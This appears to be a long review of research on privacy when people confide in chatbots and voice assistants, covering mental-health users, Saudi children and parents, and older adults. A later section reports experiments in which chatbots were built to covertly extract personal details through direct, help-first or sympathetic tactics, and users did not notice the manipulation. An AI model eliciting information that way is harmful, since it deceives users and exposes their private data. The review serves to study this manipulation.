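Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people who regularly used chatbots for their mental health, and seven believed that HIPAA (the American Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) or similar health regulations protected their conversations. HIPAA binds certain healthcare providers and their business partners, and most chatbot companies are neither. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of such users, the true share with this belief could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%.

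Kwesi and colleagues argue that participants mistook the chatbot's humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability. On this view, people assume that a chatbot that responds like a caring professional also has a professional's duties. The reasons participants gave do not fit this explanation well. One man assumed that a chatbot with a database of research would also have the relevant laws and procedures. A woman who had signed confidentiality forms with therapists thought that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked to accept contained something similar. Another man thought the same protections should apply because the information was equally sensitive whoever received it.

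Contextual integrity explains these answers better. All three participants applied the norms of healthcare to the chatbot, and none gave its warmth as the reason. Empathy may still affect how much people disclose. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which humanlike features increased people's trust and willingness to disclose. But people can trust a chatbot enough to confide in it without believing that the law protects the conversation.

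Seventeen of the 21 participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations, and 13 never read privacy policies. Vecchione and colleagues found that participants who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful, so learning more may not change much. One woman reasoned that if companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit.

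### Card numbers and trauma

Some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study worried more about exposing their financial information than their feelings. One man felt better about using ChatGPT because it had no financial information about him. Another would worry if hackers could get a credit card number or find out about his children's school. He had told a chatbot about his weight and self-image because he did not want to burden his wife, but he assumed that anyone who got into his data would be disappointed.

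People know that a trauma or an anxiety trigger is deeply personal, but they treat it as being at less risk than a card number or a home address because they struggle to picture how anyone could use it against them. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability".

The interviews only partly support this explanation. Thirteen of the 21 participants did name a harm: employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats. One feared that her problems "might be stored and hurt me later", especially when she applied for jobs. Kwesi and colleagues observe that people who feared hackers tended to remove identifying details, whereas those who feared employers or insurers seldom took any precautions. They attribute this inaction to resignation, or to participants not connecting such harms with what they typed.

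A simpler possibility is that people disclose what they need to in order to get help. Someone can talk about grief without giving a card number but not without mentioning the grief, so they might protect only the card number even if they saw both risks equally clearly. The two explanations call for different remedies, because clearer warnings would help someone who cannot imagine the harm but would do little for someone who has no other way to get help.

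Eleven of the 21 participants took no precautions. Seven of these accepted that harm was possible but thought that immediate relief mattered more, and five thought precautions were pointless. Five saw the company's use of their data as a benefit because they hoped their conversations would improve AI for others in distress. None of the 21 wanted to stop using their chatbot.

Kwesi and colleagues use the term "emergency privacy trade-offs" for decisions in which an urgent need for support outweighs concern about the future. Vecchione and colleagues describe a more gradual process with hardly any decision. Most of their participants had started by using AI for work, study or planning, and later found themselves talking to it about relationships and distress. One could not remember how this change had begun and noticed it only when a conversation upset her. By then a person may have revealed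 a good deal without the weighing of benefits against risks that the privacy calculus model assumes.

### Disclosure at one's own pace

The British interviewees liked being able to control how a conversation went. One found typing easier than speaking, because he could get into a flow without having to find the right words immediately. Another liked that ChatGPT would not raise subjects he didn't want to discuss. Compared with a therapy session, a chatbot gave them time to rewrite a sentence, stop, and come back later.

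This control also helped some people say things they had kept from professionals. One man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder had withheld information from his therapist but felt he could tell ChatGPT because it would not judge him. Several others told chatbots thoughts that seemed too "stupid" to share with anyone else.

*A Conditional Companion* treats this as surprising, since therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality, and suggests that many people are unaware of their rights. The interviews do not support that explanation. The man who withheld information from his therapist said he "knew I could" tell him, but did not feel able to. Confidentiality only stops a therapist from passing information on, and for someone who is ashamed, the worst part may be the therapist hearing it.

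Some participants nevertheless wanted their therapists to see what they had typed. One woman thought it would help if ChatGPT could tell her therapist what she was really thinking, and a man suggested that a professional could recommend a chatbot and review the conversations. This would differ from the secrecy Bernaerts and colleagues found, because the patient would have agreed to it in advance. Telling a therapist can also be awkward. One man's counsellor "wasn't very happy" to hear that he used a chatbot, and he had to explain that it had helped him when he had nobody else.

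Participants also wanted to choose what a chatbot remembered. One liked that it kept track of past conversations but did not want it to keep everything. People who confide at their own pace may well want the same control over taking something back, which is harder when the system has stored it as a note for later use.

### Wanting tailored help while holding back the facts

Yoo and colleagues gave participants scenarios about managing depression, such as setting small goals, leaving the house more often or finding a new therapist, and watched them ask the chatbot Zenny for advice. Many found the answers too general. One woman could not follow the advice to stay active because she had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Others thought Zenny should ask about their situation before listing suggestions. One of them got better ideas after telling it he disliked yoga and asking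 it to question him about his hobbies.

Participants in the same interviews were reluctant to supply such facts. They regarded their symptoms as private and expected large companies to use or sell the information. One woman feared that in the wrong hands it could "ruin a person's life and reputation". Yoo and colleagues call this the personalisation–privacy dilemma, in which a chatbot needs personal information to give useful advice but people with depression have reason to withhold it.

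Participants described this dilemma, but their behavior in the study showed much less of it. They were mostly working through invented scenarios, and the researchers had assured them that nobody would share their personal information. When participants could ask Zenny their own questions, one wrote that she had postpartum depression as well as her usual depression, and two asked about drugs by name. The fears they described were about similar services "in the open world". The study therefore cannot show how often people withhold a fact and get worse advice as a result.

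The dilemma also applies only to the details that the advice depends on. Good advice from Zenny required information about the woman's fibromyalgia, but not her name, employer or town. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) made a similar distinction, removing details when they thought that what remained would be enough for the task. One of them cut the sensitive details from a housing contract before asking about utilities. A conversation about depression is harder to trim this way, because the advice often depends on the sensitive facts.

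### Whether the protective tactics work

People in these studies described various tactics, each of which protects against only some of the people or organisations that might see a conversation.

| Tactic | What it helps with | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out names, dates and places | Makes it harder for a stranger to identify the person | Other details that identify someone in combination |
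| Vague wording, or avoiding "I" | Makes the person's situation less certain | A condition that the question itself implies |
| Talking about an invented character | Separates the story from the person | Any true details given to the character |
| A second email address | Keeps the usual address off the account | Whatever the chats reveal |
| Private browsing, or clearing the browser history | Hides visits from others who use the device | The company's copy, and the account's chat history |
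| Switching off training | Limits use of the chats in future models | The stored conversation |
| A virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address | Makes location harder to trace | The account and the text |

Several of these tactics protect less than they seem to, or address social privacy when the person is worried about companies. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. She was between 65 and 74, so the character's age revealed roughly how old she was. Another participant had set ChatGPT not to train on her messages. Kwesi and colleagues describe this as disabling message retention, but a company can stop training on a conversation and still keep it.

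A few of the British interviewees tried to protect their privacy by being careful about what they typed. One removed identifying details from documents before sharing them, and another felt safe because she was not telling her "whole intimate life story". Yoo and colleagues doubt that such care is enough, because a system may infer what people leave out even when they ask generic questions and use impersonal phrasing.

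In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can prevent this kind of inference. They showed 240 American adults short texts that indirectly revealed something about the writer, such as occupation or location, told them what an AI model could infer, and asked them to rewrite each text to prevent the inference. The rewrites succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT on the same task.

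Wang and colleagues examined 124 rewrites to compare tactics. Rewording a text without changing its facts worked in 27 of 74 cases. The other four tactics all did better. Leaving out the revealing words worked in 26 of 41 cases, using a more general term in 16 of 24, adding ambiguity in 10 of 14, and adding false or irrelevant details in 7 of 12. These four results are too close, and the numbers too small, to rank. One writer hid their qualification by changing "MBA" to "degree", while another who cut other words but kept "MBA" did not.

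These success rates are too high to apply to rewrites in general, because Wang and colleagues picked the 124 so that about half would be successes. After a rough adjustment for the overall success rate of 28%, the rates are about 40% for omission and under 20% for rewording. Real conversations are probably harder to protect, because participants knew which fact to hide, though they had been only slightly better than chance at guessing it beforehand, and because each text was short, while a person may talk to a chatbot for months. However, none of the facts concerned health, and the test measured what a model could infer when asked, which may be more than a company tries to find out.

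Inferences can also be wrong. One of Zenny's users learned that a drug she was taking is commonly prescribed for bipolar disorder, which she and her clinician had not discussed. A system that guessed her diagnosis from the drug could have got it wrong, and she would not have known to correct the guess because she would not have seen it.

Partial protection may encourage people to say more. Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study who disguised their identity felt far more comfortable talking about their emotions, and one shared most of her thoughts as long as she removed identifying details. One student in the study of students was happy to let the company train on a chat after removing most of the important information. This is sensible if the tactic works, but if it doesn't, the person has disclosed more than they would have without it.

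### What is specific to a condition

Chatbot users in general commonly share health details while withholding their names, as in earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes studies that found health conditions, email addresses and passport numbers in large public collections of chats, and notes that even people who consider themselves careful often disclose sensitive facts indirectly. The British survey of general users found the same order of priorities as Kwesi and colleagues, with far more people refusing to share bank details than health information. So intangible vulnerability does not seem to be limited to people in distress.

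People without mental health conditions can also be uneasy about confiding in a chatbot. In a representative German survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 84% of people aged 18 to 34 used chatbots for personal topics such as conflicts and decisions, but only 32% of chatbot users of all ages felt comfortable sharing personal information with them. The two figures cover different age groups, and younger users were more trusting, so they can't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that many people confide in chatbots despite some discomfort.

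The wish to escape judgement seems to depend more on stigma than on illness. In *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, men who have sex with men and transgender women in South Africa tried a chatbot for HIV and mental health support. Some valued its privacy for much the same reason as the British interviewees, and one said she did not have to worry about people judging her for seeking help. People can fear judgement for their sexuality as well as for mental illness. People whose friends accept their condition may have little need for a confidant that does not judge them.

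Distress is the most plausible reason that people with mental health conditions would make different privacy choices from other people. Kwesi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with anxiety or depression may look for less information, and that vulnerable people may accept more risk for quick relief. If so, someone might ignore a warning while distressed that they would heed once they felt better. None of the interview studies compared the same person's choices when well and when unwell, and a single interview relies on the person's memory of a crisis.

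The interview studies leave it unclear whether a diagnosis makes people more cautious. Everyone interviewed by Yoo and colleagues and by the British researchers had a diagnosis, but Yoo and colleagues' participants spoke of ruined reputations, while the British interviewees barely discussed privacy. The way researchers raised the subject may explain part of this difference. Yoo and colleagues began by explaining how they would protect the data, which brought privacy to mind before the conversation started. Kwesi and colleagues left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material but devoted most of the interview to the subject. The British researchers asked about privacy as one of several possible limits on use.

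These studies include almost no people with psychotic disorders. The British study excluded anyone with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder, and only one of Zenny's 17 users had bipolar disorder. Some people with psychosis fear that others are watching them, so a chatbot that recalls an old conversation without warning might affect them quite differently than it would someone with mild anxiety.

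## Interviews and home trials with teenagers and older adults

Teenagers and older adults may be using an account that a parent pays for, a tablet that a daughter set up, or a speaker that everyone in the room can hear, while an adult who confides in a chatbot about depression usually has their own account and password. Social privacy therefore matters to these two groups as much as institutional privacy, and they often talk about relatives in interviews.

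### Saudi children and the family account

Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, interviewed eight Saudi children aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and 10 teachers about generative AI. They recruited participants through personal contacts and word of mouth. They also collected about 2,000 posts and comments from Reddit and X and judged 643 of them relevant.

In their account, privacy in Saudi Arabia belongs to the family as well as the individual, because what one member discloses reflects on the honour of the rest. The children had learned rules that reflected this. One knew not to send ChatGPT photos of the family, another feared that photos could end up "spreading everywhere", and a third would not mention anyone's name or anything about the family.

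Most of these rules concern photos and names, and a child can follow them while still disclosing a lot of private information. A seven-year-old asked ChatGPT how to make up with her siblings, and a teacher described a student who had told it about her parents' separation. Neither conversation requires a photo or a name, but both concern the kind of matter the parents wanted to keep within the family.

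In several families, people shared one account, which saves money. One child used their mother's account, and the seven-year-old shared ChatGPT with her mother, brother and sister. People who share an account can usually read each other's chats. One parent found out this way that friends were bullying their child, which is a strong argument for letting parents look. Another child was afraid of parents seeing the chat history, and thought ChatGPT shouldn't save chats because they "could contain personal stuff". An empty history would prevent that child's parents from reading the chats, though the company might still keep a copy.

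Some people buy a share in a stranger's account through online shops or advertisements on X. One buyer found a girl's pictures and some medical information in the account's history, and thought she probably didn't know that anyone else subscribed. A user who worries only about parents and companies would miss this risk.

Few researchers seem to have asked teenagers directly about hiding chats from their parents, and the fearful child is only one of eight. Such testimony is also hard to get. One parent asked to sit in on the first interview with a child, and the child's answers echoed the parent's, so Alzahrani and Sharma interviewed the other children separately. This supports the suspicion that national surveys, which reach teenagers through a parent, undercount those who confide in AI. Even in a separate interview, a teenager with a serious secret has little reason to tell it to an adult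 their parents approved.

The study has no comparison group outside Saudi Arabia, so it can't show how much of this is particular to the country. Children elsewhere share devices and accounts too. Alzahrani and Sharma cite research by Williams, Choong and Buchanan (2023) in which children as young as six understood that privacy matters, but thought of it as protection from people such as strangers, not from companies. One finding from the Saudi interviews does seem distinctive. Children can shame their relatives by disclosing things about themselves, which gives parents their own stake in what a child types.

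### What parents want to see

Parents who have never read a child's chats have trouble saying what they would want to control. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a set of 12 invented exchanges. In one, a child asks whether they can climb on the roof to see the stars better. A language model wrote a large pool of exchanges, and four parents helped pick out realistic ones. The 24 parents said whether each exchange worried them and why, how they would change the chatbot's reply, and what they would want to know about it.

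Besides blocking bad content, parents wanted a chatbot to explain its refusals, ask what the child meant if that was unclear, correct misunderstandings, use language that suited the child's age, and pass the child on to a person when necessary. Most parents disliked replies that missed the reason behind a question, and most worried that some of the questions pointed to harmful intentions.

Parents differed in how involved they wanted to be and how much of the conversation they wanted to read. The most popular arrangement was an alert, such as a text message, when a child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. Alerts would show parents much less than the full chat history, but they would flag the conversations a teenager is most likely to want to keep private. Parents may consider a first question about sexuality sensitive, as well as a question about overdoses.

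The study shows what parents ask for when an exchange worries them. It doesn't show how often they would worry, because Driscoll and colleagues deliberately kept exchanges that looked harmless but had troubled some parents. Each exchange was a single question and answer, while children may confide in a chatbot over weeks. The researchers had tried longer dialogues with four parents, who took three to five times as long to check them and raised largely the same concerns. That was a reasonable basis for using short exchanges, though four parents is a very small sample.

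Nobody asked the children what they thought of the alerts. Using an invented child also leaves out what happens when a child discovers that a parent has been reading their chats. A real parent who is alerted to a daughter's chat has to decide whether to admit seeing it, and the daughter may respond by using another account, as Petronio's theory would predict.

### Why older adults confide in AI

Like teenagers who hide things from their parents, older adults often have people they would rather not confide in, including their grown-up children. In *When Humans Don't Feel Like an Option*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 about particular moments when they had expressed their emotions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude instead of to someone close.

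Participants sometimes talked to a chatbot because nobody else was available. Several did so around midnight or later, when they could not sleep and did not want to wake a friend. One, whose children lived overseas, described laughing at a television programme with nobody there to respond. Another lived alone and worried that anyone she tried to reach might be busy.

Others had someone to talk to but did not want to be a burden. One avoided complaining to her son because she thought he would probably see it as nagging. Participants tended to share minor or resolved problems with friends and family and keep serious ones to themselves. Some also wanted advice from outside their circle because friends could be biased.

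The remaining reason was dignity. One participant said that as people get old "you want to save face", so they don't tell a friend or neighbour about personal problems. Another knew a woman who had been too ashamed to tell anyone about trouble in her marriage.

Several of these people called the chatbot private. One described a space where nobody could see what they typed, and another said she did not have to worry that it would tell anyone her secrets. The chats may be private from friends and neighbours, but the company still receives every message. They may not be private at home either, since 12 of the 18 people lived with family.

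Shi and colleagues connect these reasons to needs that grow in later life, such as independence and respect from peers. The interviews can't establish that, because they included no younger people for comparison. Belgian students also valued chatbots for being always available, and people in the crisis study also mentioned not wanting to burden anyone. The interviews also can't show how common such use is, since everyone in the sample already used chatbots this way. Only 11 of the 18 participants were 65 or over, and five were under 60.

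*Designing with Tensions* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026), another paper by the same researchers, appears to draw on the same interviews. It reports that participants could experience a chatbot's safety responses, such as a refusal or a sudden redirection, as an interruption or a loss of control, which sometimes added to their distress. People's reasons for confiding in AI make this easier to understand. If a woman is talking to a chatbot at midnight because she doesn't want to bother her son, a chatbot that advises her to contact someone she trusts is suggesting what she was trying to avoid. That may still be the right advice if she is in danger.

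### Being overheard in shared housing

Unlike a typed chat, a voice assistant's answers can be overheard, and in shared housing someone else is often in the room. For *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held discussions with 37 residents of an American independent living facility in February and March 2025. The residents were aged 70 to 94 and averaged 80, much older than the people Shi and colleagues interviewed. The residents tried two voice-based AI companions, one that suggested events and one that helped plan meals, and discussed drawings of similar companions in use at home, with guests and in communal rooms.

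In one drawing, a woman is telling visiting relatives about upcoming events when her AI companion remarks that she hasn't been to one for over a week. In another, a woman starts eating a slice of cake beside her son, and the companion reminds her that she is pre-diabetic. Residents widely rejected these disclosures. One called them "tattling" and said that people had not moved there to report to their families on what they did all day. Another said that her health was not the business of all her friends. The paper's title comes from a resident who did not want the device in the café.

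These objections were about the companion revealing the woman's information in front of the wrong person, not about a company. The companion had the information because she had given it or because it had kept track of her habits. Contextual integrity fits this well, since the same reminder seemed acceptable to some residents when the woman was alone.

Residents reacted differently to praise. One would have liked the companion to congratulate her in public on coming to yoga, and others also welcomed encouragement as long as it revealed nothing private. But congratulating her on attending yoga would reveal that the companion tracks where she goes. Residents may therefore have cared less about whether a remark was personal than about whether it made them look incapable in front of others.

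Residents said all this in groups of six to ten neighbours, which probably affected what they said. In one group, someone described the woman in the drawings as "very lonely", and another resident thought such devices suited people with dementia. Anyone in those groups who already confided in a chatbot at night had good reason not to say so. Shi and colleagues heard from such people because they interviewed them individually.

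Living with others also had an advantage, because residents showed one another how to switch off a voice assistant and block unwanted callers. Younger relatives tended to fix a problem without explaining what they had done. One resident thought that on her own she could have become "paranoid or scared to death". Neighbours can overhear more than relatives who live elsewhere, but they also often explain how a device works. This group was unusually well educated, and about half had a postgraduate degree, so residents elsewhere may have less expert neighbours.

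*Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) summarises work by Mai Lee Chang and colleagues, who asked older adults whom an AI assistant involved in their care should work for. Participants wanted it to protect their own control for as long as possible and to share more with others if their health declined. This is difficult to apply because an older person and their relatives may disagree about whether the decline has begun.

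### What people thought Amazon was

Older adults need to know who receives their information before they can judge whether that recipient should have it. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, tested this with five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York. Each had used an Amazon Echo Show, a speaker with a screen that runs the voice assistant Alexa, for at least five weeks. The interviews took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alexa was much less conversational than current assistants.

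The researchers turned the parameters of contextual integrity into cards. One card named the sender, who was always the participant. Others named a recipient, a type of information or a condition, such as keeping the information confidential or selling it. Participants placed each combination under "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and the interviewer then added conditions to see whether the participants changed their minds.

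The table shows how many participants thought it appropriate to send each kind of information through the device. The researchers asked only three participants about the companies that make voice apps, such as an app for daily stretching.

| Information | Amazon employee or contractor (of 5) | Maker of a voice app (of 3) | Their doctor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from their doctor | 0 | 0 | 5 |
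| Questions they had asked Alexa | 4 | 1, with reservations | 1, with reservations |
| A list of their interests, based on their use | 4, one with reservations | 0 | 0 |
| The times at which they had used Alexa | 2, one with reservations | 3, one with reservations | 4, two with reservations |

Participants were willing to let doctors see the questionnaire and usually the times of use, but hardly anyone wanted them to see the questions or the list of interests, so a simple ranking of people by trustworthiness can't explain what participants chose to share. An 85-year-old woman pointed out that she might be on a dating site and not want her doctor to know.

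The Amazon column is harder to interpret because none of the five connected Amazon employees with the people who build and monitor Alexa. Most thought of Amazon as a shop that delivers parcels, and one thought first of its badly treated workers. Someone who imagines a warehouse worker reading a list of their interests may find it harmless or just odd, but might answer differently about an engineer or an advertising team. The four acceptances are therefore weak evidence that these people were content for Amazon to analyse their questions.

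Two participants first said that they didn't care about privacy or had nothing to hide, but then rejected many of the combinations. Cuadra and colleagues conclude that the cards bring out concerns that a general question misses. An hour of questions about privacy might also create some concern. But the conditions made people more willing to share in some cases and less willing in others, which suggests that they were thinking about the particular case. One man at first refused to let Amazon know when he used the device, then agreed when he learned that it might improve the product, as long as he could say yes or no.

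Some of the mistakes had practical consequences. One woman was glad that others wouldn't judge her by her questions to Alexa, and didn't want to appear "crazy". But anyone with the password to an Amazon account can see what people have said to its linked devices, and relatives often share the password to get free delivery. The same woman said good morning and good night to the device, decorated it with white stones, and trusted it more than she trusted many people. Cuadra and colleagues argue that she treated the device as her confidant, when it is closer to a telephone with a company at the other end.

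The researchers cite a comparison in which people aged 65 and over reported fewer concerns about voice assistants than younger people did. If other older people resemble the five participants in this study, some of that lower concern comes from not knowing who is involved. Five people can't show how widespread the misunderstanding is, and the researchers chose participants from groups that use less technology. The exercise was also tiring, and one participant called it "worse than going to school". Protecting older people by asking them to approve each flow of information could be tiring for the same reason.

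### Thieves, relatives and passwords

In a larger and broader set of interviews, older Americans worried mostly about criminals. In 2021, Zou, Sun and colleagues interviewed 43 people aged 65 to 89 for *Cross-Contextual Examination of Older Adults' Privacy Concerns, Behaviors, and Vulnerabilities* (2024). They asked about digital life in general, including shared accounts, healthcare, advertising, social networks and cybercrime. Only seven participants used a smart speaker or voice assistant, so the interviews show the habits older adults bring to AI rather than their opinions of it.

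About half of the participants most wanted to protect financial information, and about half named hackers, scammers or similar criminals as the main threat. A few named technology companies, usually Google or Meta. Nobody named the government, and nobody named a relative or carer, although fraud by family members is a common form of financial abuse of older people.

The residents who resented "tattling" seem to contradict this, but the questions were different. Zou and colleagues asked who might threaten a person's information, which makes people think of thieves. A daughter who learns that her mother has stayed indoors all week isn't stealing anything, but the mother loses some standing and perhaps some say over her own life. She may not think of that as a threat to her information, so surveys of older adults about "privacy threats" will probably miss it. Most of the 43 participants also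 had no carer, so fewer had experienced that kind of attention.

Half had given someone their passwords, mostly so that family could manage if they died or had an emergency. This is sensible planning, but whoever has the passwords can also use them in the meantime, and an email password may well open a chatbot account too.

Participants worried little about health information. About half trusted hospitals and smartwatch makers to look after it, and one believed that a fitness watch held no data for anyone to take. This person applied the norms of medicine to a consumer product, as did the chatbot users who thought that American health-privacy law covered their conversations. A few participants feared that insurers, lenders or employers would use a health condition against them.

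Zou and colleagues argue against treating older adults as vulnerable because of their age. Their participants thought that older and younger people faced equal risks in everything except cybercrime. Participants with lower incomes, less experience of technology or weaker digital skills had suffered more concrete harm, while others taught computer classes at their senior centres. However, the researchers excluded people with serious cognitive impairments, for whom age-related illness may matter a great deal.

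### Three days at home with an AI care assistant

Unlike interviews about a technology in general, home trials let people use it before they comment on it. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of ARC, a tablet-based voice assistant for older adults that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 completed 473 sessions, which averaged six minutes. ARC asked about their mood and memory, practised memory techniques with them, helped them set goals for exercise and social life, and invited them to talk about their past.

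The researchers adapted the Privacy Cards to ask participants how comfortable they were with sharing seven types of information with three recipients, on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). Comfort averaged 5.50 for ARC using the information to personalise its support, 5.28 for ARC passing it to clinicians, and 5.05 for ARC passing it to care partners.

All three averages are on the comfortable side of the scale, and they differ by less than half a point. The type of information made more difference. Participants were most comfortable with demographic details such as age (5.89) and least comfortable with life memories (4.59) and voice recordings (4.90). Life memories can include other people's secrets, and a recording captures a person's tone and background noise as well as their words.

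Viranda and colleagues say that their results don't establish that older people trust AI more than their doctors and families. Following contextual integrity, they treat each rating as a judgement about one flow of information, with its own recipient and purpose. A man can be comfortable with ARC using his sleep data to adjust the advice he gets, but uneasy about the data being sent to his wife, even if he trusts her far more than any machine.

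The trial's design gives further reasons for caution. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by ARC on the third, when they were more used to it. The session about the past also came on the third day, so they rated sharing life memories with clinicians and care partners before they had told ARC any. The researchers had promised that only the research team could see the data, and checked that everyone understood this. Users of a commercial assistant have no such promise, and their ratings of "use by the AI" would have to cover the company as well. The cards listed the AI as the recipient, which is how the woman with the decorated Echo saw hers, a view that Cuadra and colleagues regard as a mistake.

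The participants were also more at ease with technology than most people their age. They came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and 89% had already used a chatbot based on a language model. Of the 98 people who enrolled, 17 withdrew or did not finish, and the researchers excluded one for audio problems. People who were uncomfortable with ARC may have been more likely to drop out.

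Participants felt that ARC responded to them personally, more than its replies seem to justify. They rated how well it adapted to their health at 3.97 out of 5. The researchers measured how closely ARC's replies resembled its notes on that participant and its notes on other participants on the same subject. The replies were closer to the participant's own notes by only 0.08 standard deviations, though the measure may have missed changes in tone or pace. Still, someone could believe that their disclosures had led to better advice when the system had barely used what they disclosed.

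### Explanations and trust

An assistant can explain what information it is using each time it acts. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research that links such explanations to people's trust in AI. The researchers tested how the wording and evidence in the explanations affect older adults' reactions. They showed 140 older adults illustrated scenes with recorded speech, in which a voice assistant gives an older man reminders and emergency alerts and then explains itself.

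Each explanation relied on either something Arthur had said or sensor data. In a reminder about taking out the rubbish, for example, Robin mentions either Arthur's stated preference for Thursday mornings or that sensors have detected movement in the kitchen and a full bin. The researchers also gave Robin a warm, blunt, lively or reserved manner, without changing the facts, and each participant heard only one manner.

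Participants rated the warm assistant more favourably than the blunt one, whichever source it cited. Explanations based on sensors helped most in emergencies, and more when Robin was reserved. In an emergency, people apparently find an account of what has just happened in the house more convincing than a remembered preference.

These ratings cover several kinds of opinion about Robin and its explanations, so they don't measure trust alone. Because every version included an explanation, the experiment can't show whether explaining is better than not explaining. Participants also judged events in Arthur's home, where the sensors were already in place, and it is easier to approve of a sensor that detects a fire there than to agree to have one in your own kitchen.

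The effect of warmth is somewhat concerning. The warm and blunt versions gave people exactly the same information about what the system had stored or sensed, but people thought better of the warm one. A company could therefore improve its product's reputation with a kinder script without telling users more about where their information goes. The woman who trusted her Echo more than she trusted many people needed to know that her information went to Amazon, and a gentler voice would not have made that clearer.

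Other people can also overhear spoken explanations. It matters little if a visitor learns that Arthur puts the rubbish out on Thursdays. But if the assistant reminds him in front of his daughter to take the stairs slowly, and explains that he mentioned a fall last week, she learns about the fall before he has decided whether to tell her.

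## Experiments on what makes people disclose more

The experiment with Robin showed that a warm manner improves people's opinion of an assistant, but it did not show whether they tell it more. To test that, researchers have to vary how a system behaves and record what people say to it. Most such experiments used students or adults recruited online, so they provide little direct evidence about the four groups.

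### Chatbots built to collect personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 adults to one of 12 chatbots, each of which combined one of three language models with one of four ways of behaving. One was to chat ordinarily. The other three were to seek personal information by asking outright, by helping first and then asking, or by asking in a sympathetic, reciprocal way, as a friend might. Participants chatted about whatever they liked and learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, and its results closely matched those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand.

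| Manner | Personal details obtained | People caught giving false details (40 in all) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, mostly close to none | 3 | – |
| Sympathetic | More than the ordinary chatbot | 4 | No different from the ordinary chatbot |
| Helped first, then asked | Most, level with asking outright | 17 | Lower than the ordinary chatbot |
| Asked outright | Most, level with helping first | 16 | Lower than the ordinary and sympathetic chatbots |

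The effect was large. A rough calculation from the paper's test statistic suggests that manner accounted for about 44% of the variation in people's rankings from least to most forthcoming.

Sympathetic chatbots collected fewer details than the two blunter kinds, but nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with them. Discomfort came up in about a third of the conversations with chatbots that asked outright, and one participant said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic manner the most effective, which is true only if avoiding suspicion counts as well as obtaining information. Some of the extra details the blunter chatbots collected were invented. The researchers checked some answers against participants' profiles on the recruitment site, and 33 of the 40 people they caught giving false details had talked to one of the blunter kinds. It is therefore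 unclear which manner obtained the most true information.

The chatbots differed both in manner and in how often they asked for personal details. The ordinary chatbot hardly asked for any in about 85% of its conversations, while the other three kinds asked at similar rates to each other. The gap between the ordinary and sympathetic chatbots may therefore come mostly from asking. Among the chatbots that did ask, sympathy made people less suspicious and more honest but did not make them give more details. A chatbot that sympathised without asking would have separated the two effects and been closer to the products most people use.

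People mostly disclosed mild details such as their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The experiment shows that a friendly chatbot can build a profile of someone in a single conversation, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could get them to reveal a diagnosis or their sexual orientation.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a web form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. On the form, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the three kinds of prying chatbot. Timing may explain some of the difference, because people filled in the form before the chat, when they had not yet received any help and had little reason to answer.

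Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Power of Words* with 84 people, using chatbots that secretly sought a particular kind of information while helping with a task. Persuasive techniques roughly tripled disclosure of that information compared with a chatbot that sought it without them. Even without the techniques, the chatbot obtained private information in 54.8% of cases. That figure must cover private information of any kind, since three times 54.8% would exceed 100%.

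Participants did not notice the manipulation and often assumed the chatbot needed the information to give good advice. They rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. In both experiments, users' trust did not indicate whether a chatbot was collecting information about them. A survey in which people say they trust a companion app is therefore poor evidence that the app is trustworthy.

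### Information nobody asked for

People also disclose a lot without being asked, because the material they are working on contains personal information. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, researchers watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The material contained names, birth dates and social security numbers. The researchers encouraged the students to treat it as real but did not mention that the study was about privacy.

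In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One student left out some details at first but stopped doing so in later tasks. The tenth hardly used the chatbot. None opened the settings for memory or model training, although both were available from the profile icon. Most of the students who trimmed sensitive details did so in the second session, after a notice had pointed those details out.

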